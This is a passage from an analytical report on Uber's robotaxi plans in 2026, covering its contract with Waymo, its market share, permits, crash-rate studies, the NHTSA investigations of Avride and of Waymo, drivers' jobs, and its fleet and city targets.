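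The best test will come in Austin and Atlanta in early 2028, when riders can book the same cars through two apps. If Waymo's app quickly fills most of the cars, the argument that developers need Uber will look weak. If many riders keep booking through Uber, and Waymo renews the contract after May, Uber will have shown that even the strongest developer wants the customers it brings.

Other evidence should arrive sooner. Uber's position would improve if two or three developers besides Waymo each ran hundreds of driverless cars on its network, because Uber could then switch between them. It would also improve if Waymo's empty miles stayed high after its new areas opened. If those miles fell while Waymo still used only its own app, that would show that Waymo can fill its cars alone. The terms of new contracts matter too, because developers that need Uber should be willing to accept long agreements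 and give Uber a substantial cut of the fare, while those that don't will ask for short agreements.

### Uber's share where robotaxis are common

Uber's main evidence that Waymo is not hurting it is its market share in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, which Khosrowshahi said in August was higher than a year earlier. This could be true even though Waymo has grown, but independent data support it only weakly.

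Two companies can both gain share only if someone else loses it. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, is most likely to lose share, followed by ordinary taxis. If the whole market grows, they can lose share without losing many rides. Uber's share can also appear to rise because Waymo is left out of the count. The table uses invented numbers to show both effects.

| | Last year | This year, if Lyft and taxis lose most | This year, if Waymo gains from everyone |
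|---|---|---|---|
| Uber rides | 60 | 74 | 69 |
| Waymo rides | 10 | 20 | 22 |
| Lyft and taxi rides | 30 | 26 | 29 |
| All rides | 100 | 120 | 120 |
| Uber's share of all rides | 60% | 62% | 58% |
| Uber's share with Waymo left out | 67% | 74% | 70% |

In the last column, Uber gives more rides than before, and its share rises if Waymo is excluded, but its share of the whole market falls. Anyone checking Uber's statement therefore needs to know whether Uber's measure includes Waymo's rides.

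In September, Waymo served a little over 120 square miles of Los Angeles, while Uber covers the whole metropolitan area. Uber could therefore lose riders where Waymo operates and make up for it in the suburbs. Those suburban gains would still be useful business, but they would not show that Uber can compete with robotaxis, and Waymo's service area is growing.

The timing also favoured Uber. Its statement covered the second quarter, when Waymo had stopped using freeways and Waymo's California rides fell from about 330,000 a week in April to 315,000 in June. Airport trips and other long rides are harder without freeways, and some of those riders may have gone back to Uber. Waymo's rides fell further over the summer, then rose about 24% in September, once its cars returned to freeways. Uber's share in the last quarter of 2026 will therefore be a much better test.

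The evidence from drivers in Los Angeles is less encouraging for Uber. The data company Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers there had worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*). If Uber's trips in the city were growing strongly, one might expect its drivers to have more work.

Both claims could still be true. The analysis covers Lyft's drivers as well as Uber's, so a sharp fall at Lyft could hide growth at Uber. More people may also be driving, leaving fewer trips for each. Gridwise measures change since Waymo's arrival, while Uber compares itself with mid-2025, when Waymo was already well established in Los Angeles. Uber could have lost share when Waymo first opened and regained some since.

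The simplest explanation for a recovery is that Uber had cut its fares, particularly in California. Phoenix is therefore a cleaner test, but the comparison there is complicated by Waymo's departure from Uber's app in the spring. Waymo rides booked through Uber had counted as Uber trips, so Uber had to replace them before its total could grow.

Riders also compare waiting times. Khosrowshahi said that robotaxis were still somewhat slower than human drivers, which helps Uber with people in a hurry. Waymo sells priority pickups, which suggests that its regular riders sometimes wait longer than they would like. Waits should get shorter as Waymo adds cars, and the miles its cars drive empty, though they cost Waymo money, may already put a car closer to the next rider. A proper comparison would involve requesting the same trips on Uber, Lyft and Waymo at the same times and recording the price and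 the wait. If Uber held its share only where it was much cheaper, it would be paying for that share with lower fares.

For now, Waymo is too small to do much damage to Uber as a whole. Its 500,000 weekly trips are less than 0.2% of the roughly 300 million that Uber handles, including deliveries. The risk is concentrated in a few large cities, so investors can judge it better from Uber's results there than from its national growth.

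### Lyft and the Chinese developers

Lyft competes with Uber for fleet work as well as for riders, which weakens Uber's position with Waymo. Waymo has used both companies, along with specialist fleet companies, to help run its cars. A developer that wants depots and cleaning can therefore ask several companies to bid for the work, and it can buy these services without giving Uber its riders. This competition makes Uber's fleet services less valuable.

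Uber is in a stronger position outside the United States. Its Chinese partners, WeRide, Baidu and Pony.ai, have working self-driving systems but are little known to riders abroad, so they have more to gain from Uber's app than Waymo does in San Francisco. They also give Uber alternatives to the American developers where governments allow Chinese systems on the road.

Waymo plans to launch in London, as do Uber's partners Wayve and Baidu. In August, Transport Topics reported that Uber and Wayve expected to launch first, but with a safety operator in each car, because they had chosen to start under an ordinary private-hire licence. They would need further approval to remove the operator, so Waymo could launch later and still be the first to offer driverless rides in the city.

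## Permits, safety problems and drivers' jobs (2025 and 2026)

No single authority can approve Uber's whole robotaxi plan. In the United States, the federal government sets vehicle standards, and each state decides whether cars may drive themselves on its public roads. Britain has its own system, in which London's transport authority plays a large part.

### Permits

| Place | Approval | Who grants it | What it allows |
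|---|---|---|---|
| California | Testing permit | Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Tests with a safety driver |
| California | Driverless testing permit | DMV | Tests with nobody at the wheel |
| California | Deployment permit | DMV | Use by the public |
| California | Passenger service permit | California Public Utilities Commission | Paid rides |
| United States | Exemption from vehicle standards | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | Commercial use of a car without normal controls |
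| London | Private-hire licences | Transport for London | Paid rides with a licensed driver in the car |
| London | Permit for automated passenger services | The British government, with Transport for London's consent | Rides with no driver |

California matters most to the American part of the plan, because Nuro, Nvidia, Rivian and Volkswagen systems are all due to launch there. The state adopted stricter rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A developer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to deploy its cars. According to Automotive Fleet, it must drive 50,000 miles at each stage and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. Nuro reached the second stage in April, when it received its driverless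 testing permit.

A company with a DMV permit needs a separate permit from the Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides. The commission also regulates Uber's ordinary service in the state.

According to Inside Global Tech, the new rules have also let police issue a notice to the company since 1 July if they see its driverless car break a traffic law. The company must respond within 72 hours. *Driverless cars can now get citations* (Rodriguez, 2026) reported that local officials can keep driverless cars out of certain areas during an emergency.

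At the federal level, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sets standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and carmakers certify that their own cars comply. None of these standards covers how well software drives. Waymo's current cars have steering wheels and pedals, so they need no exemption from them. The Lucid and Rivian robotaxis are versions of ordinary SUVs and should not need one either.

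Zoox does need an exemption from federal safety standards, because its robotaxi has no steering wheel, brake pedal or mirrors. In August 2025 NHTSA let Zoox demonstrate the car, and in July 2026 it approved commercial use. NHTSA (2026) exempted the car until 31 July 2028 from parts of eight standards, including those for wipers, rear visibility and brakes. It reasoned that the car was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard, and that requiring full compliance would keep it off the market.

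Zoox is allowed to build up to 2,500 exempt cars a year, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. It had 105 at the time. Even the full 5,000 would be about 4% of the 120,000 vehicles that Uber's partners have committed, and Zoox also needs cars for its own app.

As a condition of the exemption, the Zoox cars will operate under "Operational Authorizations" from NHTSA, which the agency may expand as the driving system matures. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) noted that NHTSA acknowledged in the same ruling that it has limited authority over self-driving cars. Zoox has therefore accepted closer federal supervision than a company faces when it puts similar software in an ordinary car.

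Tesla instead certified its Cybercab itself, though the car also lacks a steering wheel and pedals. In September NHTSA began reviewing the process and data behind that certification, according to Holt (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab is under federal investigation almost immediately after hitting the streets*. The review covers about 1,000 Cybercabs, ABC News' *Feds launch probe into Tesla's deployment of Cybercab vehicles with no brakes* (2026) reported. The dispute may not last, because NHTSA is rewriting several standards and says individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. It has also started work on national performance standards for self-driving cars.

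Uber and Wayve cannot remove the safety operator in London until they have a permit under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, and Transport for London must agree to the permit.

Washington, DC, was still debating its rules in August. Khosrowshahi told analysts on Uber's call that month that robotaxis could not be allowed to block the streets during a presidential motorcade. Uber has a commercial interest in the outcome and has lobbied there for rules that favour platforms with human drivers.

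### How often driverless cars crash

The best recent independent study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared crashes involving self-driving cars with those involving human drivers in the same areas and years. It was published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund.

Robotaxi and human crash records are hard to compare because robotaxi companies must report even minor contact to NHTSA, while many human drivers never report a dented bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each robotaxi crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22% of the crashes. They then compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in state databases of police-reported crashes.

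Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, Collision Repair Mag reported. Waymo's rate was 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, which counts against the worry that cautious robotaxis cause these crashes by braking unpredictably.

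Waymo publishes its own comparison, which uses the same federal crash reports but covers far more miles, 271.3 million by June 2026. The table shows both comparisons. Their figures may differ because they measure different kinds of crash.

| Area | IIHS: crashes worth reporting to police, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo: crashes with a reported injury, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower | 71% lower |
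| Los Angeles | 71% lower | 65% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower | 90% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher | 84% lower |
| Atlanta | Not covered | 87% lower |
| All areas | 68% lower | 82% lower |

The Austin result in the IIHS study is very weak evidence because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. Human drivers would have had two or three crashes over that distance, so one more crash could change the result completely. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city.

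The gap in San Francisco is harder to explain. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the IIHS figure might reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. If San Francisco's police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, human drivers there look safer in the data than they are. Waymo also adjusts its human benchmark for the parts of the city where its cars drive most, which raises the benchmark if those streets are more dangerous.

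Waymo's figures for Austin and Atlanta matter most to Uber, because the public can hail a Waymo there only through Uber's app. Over 29.7 million miles in the two cities, Waymo's rates imply 18 crashes with a reported injury, compared with about 124 for human drivers at the benchmark rates.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo now carries passengers and crashes can be more severe. The IIHS study also ends in 2024 and depends on the researchers' interpretation of the companies' own reports. However, human drivers do not report every crash, which biases the IIHS result against Waymo, so the true difference may be larger. Waymo cites an NHTSA estimate that people do not report 60% of property-damage crashes.

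Insurance claims offer a separate check on safety, because the injured person or the owner of the damaged car has a reason to file one. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises research covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when Waymo was compared only with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance features.

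### Why Waymo's record does not cover Uber's other partners

These results apply only to one company's software, sensors and operating rules. Wayve, Nuro and Avride use different systems, so one company's crash rate cannot be applied to another.

Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company had published enough mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports, but it has no mileage data, so it can compare only the types of crash. It might show that a developer's cars have an unusual share of lane-change crashes, but it can't show how often those cars crash.

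A system can be classed as Level 4 and still be unsafe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. Uber's partners probably have far better systems, but they have to demonstrate that with their own cars.

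California's 50,000-mile requirement is too short to show that a system is as safe as a human driver. Human drivers in the IIHS study had a police-reported crash about once every 250,000 miles. A system that crashed five times as often would have more than a one-in-three chance of finishing a 50,000-mile stage without such a crash. Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on the safety case.

A developer can better estimate the distance it needs with a simple statistical rule. If its cars drive some number of miles without a crash, their highest plausible crash rate per mile, at 95% confidence, is three divided by that number. To show that its crash rate is below the human rate in the IIHS study, a developer would need about 750,000 miles without a police-reportable crash. Twenty cars would take about nine months to drive that far at Waymo's average of 1,000 miles a week each.

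Serious injuries are much rarer. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so a developer would need more than 14 million miles without one. The same twenty cars would take nearly 14 years to drive that far, while 700 cars would take about five months. New developers will have to put large fleets on the road before anyone can measure how well their cars prevent the worst crashes.

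### The investigation of Avride

Avride's record is the clearest evidence of how a newer system performs on Uber's network, and it is not encouraging. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's roughly 200 cars after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), the agency understood that some of the cars were working on Uber's app in Dallas, where many of the crashes happened.

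Videos showed the cars moving into occupied lanes, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the road. The crashes damaged property and allegedly caused one minor injury. A safety operator was in the driver's seat every time.

Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles in August. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride acknowledged that its system could swerve or merge without leaving enough room for a vehicle in the next lane. This could happen too suddenly for the operator to prevent a collision. In the 2018 Tempe crash, the operator wasn't watching the road, but even an attentive operator might not have been able to prevent some of Avride's crashes.

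Avride said it had already fixed the problem with updates it finished installing by 27 April, nine days before NHTSA opened its investigation. A further update warns the operator of a possible collision. The recall covers only sideways movements, but NHTSA was also investigating the failures to slow down and to avoid stationary objects.

Sixteen crashes could be many or few for 200 cars, depending on how far they drove and how serious the crashes were. Uber could help by asking every partner to publish its mileage, as Waymo does.

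### School buses and other failures

Waymo's most persistent problem has been its cars illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, the two cities where it works with Uber. The buses had red lights flashing or a stop arm out, and passing them is illegal because children may be crossing. Austin's school district documented 19 cases, according to Michigan Public (2025).

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a television station showed a Waymo driving around a bus in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a recall in December. The violations continued, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigated one of them.

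At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), five other vehicles also passed the bus.

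The human drivers did no better that morning. A software update alone would not have corrected the assistant's mistake. Waymo would have to train its assistants better or stop the car from acting on an answer that contradicts what its sensors detect. Other robotaxi companies that use remote assistance face the same design question.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it has had no school-bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). That is a good sign, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car can break the law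 without receiving a citation.

Waymo reported no collisions in these incidents when it filed the recall, so they would not appear in the crash statistics. A low crash rate is strong evidence of safety in general, but it may not reflect a rare failure that has not yet hurt anyone.

Waymo also recalled 3,791 driving systems in May 2026 because the software might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it, according to *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Waymo limited where and how its cars could operate while it worked on a permanent fix. Zoox had a separate recall over how its cars handled heavy smoke.

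Emergency vehicles and power cuts, which Khosrowshahi listed alongside school buses in August, can also cause problems without a collision. A crash study would rarely count a car that stops in front of a fire engine, but someone could die because of the delay. A power cut affects every car in an area at once, so a fleet may need help from its remote assistants at dozens of junctions in the same few minutes.

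More robotaxis would make both problems worse. Several hundred stalled cars, for example, could block a city's main roads. Using several developers may help Uber, because their systems are less likely to fail in the same way.

### What happens to drivers

Robotaxis are still too few to affect most of Uber's 10.2 million drivers and couriers, but the committed vehicles could change that. If all 120,000 were in service and made 25 trips a day each, they would make 21 million trips a week, about 7% of Uber's current total. Uber's drivers and couriers average about 29 trips a week each, so the robotaxis would make as many trips as more than 700,000 of them. The effect would be largest in the big cities where robotaxis launch first.

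Gridwise found that drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less since Waymo arrived, which is consistent with robotaxis taking their trips. But a driver who works fewer hours will usually earn less even if hourly pay stays the same. A better study would track hourly earnings, counting unpaid waiting time, and compare them with hourly earnings in similar cities without robotaxis.

Uber responds that robotaxis can make the market bigger. It says cheaper or more reliable rides would attract new customers, and human drivers would still serve the trips that robotaxis can't. Uber cites its growth in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Phoenix, though its fare cuts in California could explain much of that growth.

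Individual drivers may lose work even if the market grows, because more people are sharing the extra trips. Krishnamurthy announced a record number of drivers in the second quarter, according to Transport Topics. Drivers as a group will keep their current work only if total demand grows by at least as many trips as robotaxis make. That is easier while robotaxis make less than 0.5% of trips than it would be if they made 7%.

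Some drivers will find work in depots or as safety operators, but there may be fewer of these jobs than driving jobs, and they may be in other places. For example, the remote assistant who responded to the Waymo in Austin was more than a thousand miles away.

The Teamsters, a large American union, have campaigned for laws requiring a human safety operator in self-driving vehicles. Such a law would preserve a job in every car but remove most of the financial reason for using robotaxis. Uber's proposed 85% minimum for human-driven trips in New Jersey would protect drivers' share of the work without requiring an operator in each robotaxi.

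### The case for going slowly

When John Colantuoni of the bank Jefferies asked about regulation in August, Khosrowshahi said that lawmakers had real concerns about jobs, safety and congestion. He argued that companies should discuss these openly and that "sometimes you got to slow down to drive sustainable regulation". He compared robotaxis with data centres, saying that AI companies had arguably pushed these through too quickly, using confidentiality agreements, and then faced a public backlash.

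A robotaxi company needs the goodwill of the cities it serves, and a bad incident involving one developer's cars can turn voters against all developers. The school-bus cases show that even the most experienced developer can wrongly believe it has fixed a problem.

The approach also suits Uber commercially, because slower regulation gives it more time to develop partners besides Waymo. Waymo is ready to expand now, while several of Uber's other partners still use safety operators or have yet to launch. In a two-year delay, Waymo would lose many more rides than those partners would.

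If Waymo's figures are right, delay also means more injury crashes. Its cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the human benchmark, or about 12 fewer a week at the 3.9 million miles a week they drove in the second quarter. Nobody can yet make the same calculation for Nuro, Wayve or Avride.

Regulators could judge each developer on its own record and let those with good evidence of safety expand sooner. That would probably help Waymo first and leave Uber's newer partners waiting until they had driven enough miles. A rule that slowed every developer equally would be better for Uber, at least until its partners' cars start arriving in large numbers and Uber needs permission to use them.

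## What has been delivered so far (August to December 2026)

By early December 2026, riders could book self-driving cars through Uber in about eight cities, one more than in August. Uber's newer partners made their clearest progress late in the year. Zoox put its robotaxis on Uber's app for the first time, Nuro began testing Lucid's cars with nobody at the wheel, and Motional started driverless rides in Las Vegas on 2 December. But the San Francisco Bay Area service, which Uber had promised for 2026, has slipped to 2027, and Uber will almost certainly miss its target of 15 cities by the end of the year.

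### Where riders can book a robotaxi

| City | Partner | On Uber since | Vehicles | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | Waymo | March 2025 | More than 300 in September | No |
| Atlanta | Waymo | June 2025 | More than 200 in September | No |
| Dallas | Avride | Late 2025 | Part of a fleet of roughly 200 in spring | Yes, in spring |
| Arlington, Texas (probable) | May Mobility | After November 2025 | Not known | Not known |
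| Las Vegas | Motional, and probably Zoox | Motional's driverless service began on 2 December 2026 | Not known | No |
| Abu Dhabi and Riyadh | WeRide | By November 2025 | Not known | Not known |
| Dubai | WeRide | Between November 2025 and August 2026 | Not known | Not known |

Arlington is the least certain entry among the seven cities Uber counted as live in August. The other six are Austin, Atlanta, Dallas, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh. Uber had named Arlington alongside Dallas as a coming launch in November 2025, according to TipRanks' *Uber sees AV deployments in at least 10 cities*. The seventh city could instead be Las Vegas, where Motional's cars had been on the app before. But ANI's *Uber Q2* (2026) reported that Uber planned eight more cities on top of the seven, and the eight launches named in August included Las Vegas. If Uber had already counted Las Vegas, the December total would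 still be seven.

Motional, which belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, has moved to driverless rides on Uber in Las Vegas (Broderick, 2026, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). Its cars first appeared on Uber there four years earlier, with operators aboard. If every partner took that long, few of the services starting now would be driverless before 2030. Nuro has moved much faster, going from road tests with operators to driverless tests in just under a year.

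Zoox had planned to join Uber in Las Vegas, so its cars are probably there now. *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber* (Singh, 2026) lists Zoox among more than 30 self-driving partners. Only five or six of them supply the robotaxis in the table. The rest have yet to launch, or may not carry passengers but do other work, such as deliveries or trucking.

Las Vegas may be the first city where two developers offer driverless rides through Uber. That would test Uber's argument that competing developers will accept terms more favorable to Uber than a single strong developer would. The test would be limited at first because Zoox has a small fleet and needs some of the cars for its own app.

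### The launches promised in August

| City | Partner | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Zoox | Zoox's cars are on Uber, and Motional runs a driverless service |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Nuro and Lucid | Driverless tests; public rides planned for January to March 2027 |
| London | Wayve and Baidu | Wayve had clearance for 15 cars with operators in August; public opening unconfirmed |
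| Tokyo | Wayve, with Nissan | Public opening unconfirmed |
| Zagreb | Pony.ai and Verne | Opening on Uber unconfirmed |

The Bay Area matters most to the larger plan because it is where Uber will introduce the Lucid Gravity, the first car it ordered in large numbers. Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced on 24 November that they had begun driverless tests on public roads. *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis* (Moon, 2026) described the cars as almost ready for the public. The tests are taking place in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, not in San Francisco, where the headline placed them, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). These suburban cities are some 30 miles to the south and have wider streets and fewer pedestrians than central San Francisco. The companies plan to add more Bay Area cities in 2027.

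Uber's driverless tests in the Bay Area use Nuro's software, so they will show whether Uber can launch a robotaxi service with a system and a car that other companies make. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) presents the tests as Uber's return to a business it left nearly ten years ago. Uber gave up its own driving system six years ago, at the end of 2020, and isn't testing a new one.

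Nuro had tested the Gravity around the clock in the Bay Area and Houston since December 2025, always with an operator in the driver's seat. Before removing the operator, it ran the car empty on a closed course in Las Vegas. Faisal writes that those tests included encounters with pedestrians and other road users who broke right-of-way rules. A closed course lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation many times without putting the public at risk, but they can only test situations they have thought of. Nuro also used large-scale simulation, which can vary each situation at far lower cost.

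Uber's employees will be the first passengers. The companies still need California's deployment and passenger service permits before the public can pay for rides. The mileage should not delay them. If the new requirement of 50,000 driverless test miles applies to Nuro, three cars each driving 1,000 miles a week, Waymo's average, could meet it by the end of March. The regulators' reviews are harder to predict.

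Meeting that requirement would still provide little evidence of safety. Twenty cars driving at the same pace would cover about 360,000 miles by the end of March, roughly half of the 750,000 crash-free miles Nuro would need to show that its cars crash less often than human drivers. Its tests with operators add useful evidence, but an operator may prevent crashes that the software would have caused.

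In London, the 15 Wayve cars cleared in August would add a city to Uber's count but very little capacity. At 25 trips a day each, they would make 375 trips a day and take about nine months to give one ride to each of the 100,000 people who had signed up.

### From "at least 10" cities to "as many as 15"

In November 2025 Uber expected to be live in "at least 10 cities by the end of 2026", according to remarks quoted by TipRanks. By February 2026 the target was 15, and in August Khosrowshahi wrote "as many as 15". Because the wording changed from a minimum to a maximum, finishing the year with 10 cities would be consistent with both the November and August statements.

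The list of cities has also changed since November 2025, when Uber named Arlington, Dallas, Dubai, London, Los Angeles, Munich and the Bay Area for launches in 2026 or 2027. Dallas and Dubai are live, and Arlington probably is. Munich could begin early in 2027 with safety operators, according to *Bericht* (2026), a German news report that cites Autobrains founder Igal Raichelgauz. Tokyo, Zagreb, Las Vegas, Zurich and Madrid were not on the November list, though Uber had promised "many more". Adding cities gave Uber more chances to reach a higher total, even if some launches came late.

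Those remarks also listed Abu Dhabi, Atlanta, Austin and Riyadh as the cities where Uber had already launched. They left out Phoenix, although Waymo's cars were on Uber's app there at the time. If Uber never counted Phoenix, losing those cars in 2026 did not reduce the total it reports.

With the Bay Area delayed, the launches named in August can no longer bring Uber to 15 cities. If Las Vegas brought the count to eight, opening London, Tokyo, Zagreb, Los Angeles, Zurich and Madrid by 31 December would raise it only to 14. To reach 15, Uber would need another city that was not on the list, or it would have to count the Bay Area based on employees' rides, which would stretch the meaning of "live". Reaching 10 is much easier because it would take only two of the six.

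A delay of a few months matters little if the service then grows quickly. The number of cars is a better guide than the number of cities to how close Uber is to the fleet its partners have promised.

### 700 vehicles in 2026 and 2,000 in 2027

Uber gave its first firm near-term numbers with its third-quarter results on 4 November. Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on the network by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 about a year later.

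News outlets disagree about the second date. ABC Bourse's French version of Khosrowshahi's statement has "d'ici 2027", which usually means "by 2027". Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung* (2026) gives the end of 2027, and Insider Monkey's *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027* gives only "in 2027". A deadline at the start of 2027 can't be right, because Uber would have to go from 700 cars to 2,000 overnight, so the end of the year is the safest reading.

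It is also unclear whether the 700 includes cars with safety operators. If "fully autonomous" means that nobody sits at the wheel, those cars are excluded, and Uber's app could have somewhat more than 700 robotaxis. If the term covers every Level 4 car, fewer than 700 are driverless. This affects only the smaller partners' counts, because Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta have no operators.

There were more than 500 of those Waymo cars in September. If Uber reaches 700 robotaxis including them, the other six or so cities will share at most about 200, or roughly 33 each. That is enough for a rider to get one occasionally, but too few to keep waits short across a large city.

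Partners have committed 120,000 vehicles, of which 700 is about 0.6% and 2,000 about 1.7%. Uber gave no deadline for the full number, so it isn't behind schedule. The table shows how fast the network would have to grow after 2027 to reach 120,000, assuming the same percentage growth every year.

| End of year | To reach 120,000 by the end of 2030 | To reach 120,000 by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
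| 2027 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 7,800 | 4,500 |
| 2029 | 30,700 | 10,300 |
| 2030 | 120,000 | 23,300 |
| 2031 | | 52,900 |
| 2032 | | 120,000 |

To reach 120,000 robotaxis by 2030, Uber's fleet would have to nearly quadruple every year. To reach that number by 2032, it would have to multiply by about 2.3 every year. Uber expects its fleet to multiply by almost 2.9 in 2027. If it kept up that rate, it would pass 120,000 near the end of 2031.

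Percentages make the expansion look easier than it is, because a small fleet can triple with a few deliveries. In 2027 Uber needs to add about 25 cars a week. From 2028 it would have to add about 760 a week on average to reach 120,000 by 2030, or 450 a week to get there by 2032, and each car would need charging, cleaning and a permit.

If worldwide sales of Level 4 cars for ride services grow at the steady rate implied by S&P Global Mobility's forecast, they will total about 150,000 from 2028 to 2030. Uber's network would need 118,000 of them, or nearly 80%. With a deadline of 2032, it would need about 29% of roughly 410,000. That share is still very high for a network that now has fewer robotaxis than Waymo, but it isn't absurd for a company working with dozens of partners. The forecast could be too low, as many forecasts about AI have been. On these numbers, 120,000 by 2030 looks very unlikely,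 and 2032 looks possible only if several suppliers succeed at once.

If Waymo's 500 cars left when its contract ends in May 2028, Uber would have to replace a quarter of a 2,000-car fleet before the fleet could grow.

### What Lucid has to deliver

Lucid has the largest firm order, so its progress affects both the 2027 target and the final total. Uber and its fleet partners are due to receive 10,000 Gravitys and at least 25,000 of the cheaper Midsize robotaxis. If the Gravitys arrive evenly over six years, deliveries will be about 1,700 a year, more than the 1,300 cars Uber needs to add in 2027.

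The target of 2,000 is modest if the Bay Area service opens by March and grows steadily. If it opens late, Uber would have to find most of those cars elsewhere, and its other partners have small fleets. Even finished Gravitys could not carry paying riders until Nuro's software was ready and California gave permission.

The Midsize matters more in the long run, although production of the robotaxi version is not due to start until late 2028. The next table shows how many cars Lucid and Rivian would supply in total if each Lucid order were spread evenly over six years and Rivian delivered all 10,000 cars of its first phase by 2030.

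| | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid Gravity | 6,700 | 10,000 |
| Lucid Midsize | 8,300 | 16,700 |
| Rivian R2 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 25,000 | 36,700 |
| Still needed for 120,000 | 95,000 | 83,300 |

The assumption about Rivian is generous, because the companies expect only "thousands" of driverless R2s by the end of 2031. Uber could take the Lucids faster, since six years is only the deadline. But Lucid would also have to build them faster, and it is a small carmaker that needed $750 million from Uber and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund in April.

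A one-year delay to the Midsize would remove about 4,200 cars from each total. That is only 3.5% of the 120,000, so the delay would not ruin the plan by itself. The greater danger is higher costs, because Uber would have to rely for longer on the more expensive Gravity, or on cars that developers supply on their own terms.

A delay would hurt Lucid sooner than Uber, because Lucid spends money on the cars long before it is paid for them. If Lucid cut spending on the Midsize to save cash, it could deliver the cars late and jeopardize the order that is supposed to bring cash in. Uber's best protection is to keep buying from other carmakers, though a new partner starting in 2027 would probably not deliver large numbers of cars before the Midsize arrives.

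### New commitments since August

Uber's most specific new promise is in Dubai. On 18 November it committed $50 million to expand its self-driving services there, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026). The money is meant to bring driverless rides to Jumeirah, Downtown Dubai and the financial district by 2027. Hotels and offices in these areas produce trips throughout the day, so robotaxis should be easier to keep occupied there than in a quiet suburb.

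The sum is half a percent of the $10 billion. If Uber spent the whole sum on $75,000 cars, it could buy about 670, nearly as many as it expects to have worldwide at the end of 2026. It will probably buy far fewer, because chargers, depots and staff also cost money and a partner may own the cars. The commitment does include a sum, places and a date together, which the August announcement did not for the whole plan.

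Autobrains would supply the driving system in Munich. The service would add a European city to Uber's count, but it would not make robotaxi rides cheaper to provide because it would start with safety operators.

Uber's partners are also finding customers without it. WeRide, which works with Uber in the Gulf, is expanding into Denmark with GreenMobility, a smaller local operator of shared vehicles, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*. A partner with several ways to reach riders will find it easier to refuse Uber's terms.

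### The September job cuts

Uber cut about 10% of its workforce in September, a month after announcing the $10 billion. Ehsan linked the two, but there is little evidence that robotaxis caused the cuts, and Krishnamurthy had given other reasons for Uber's slower hiring in August.

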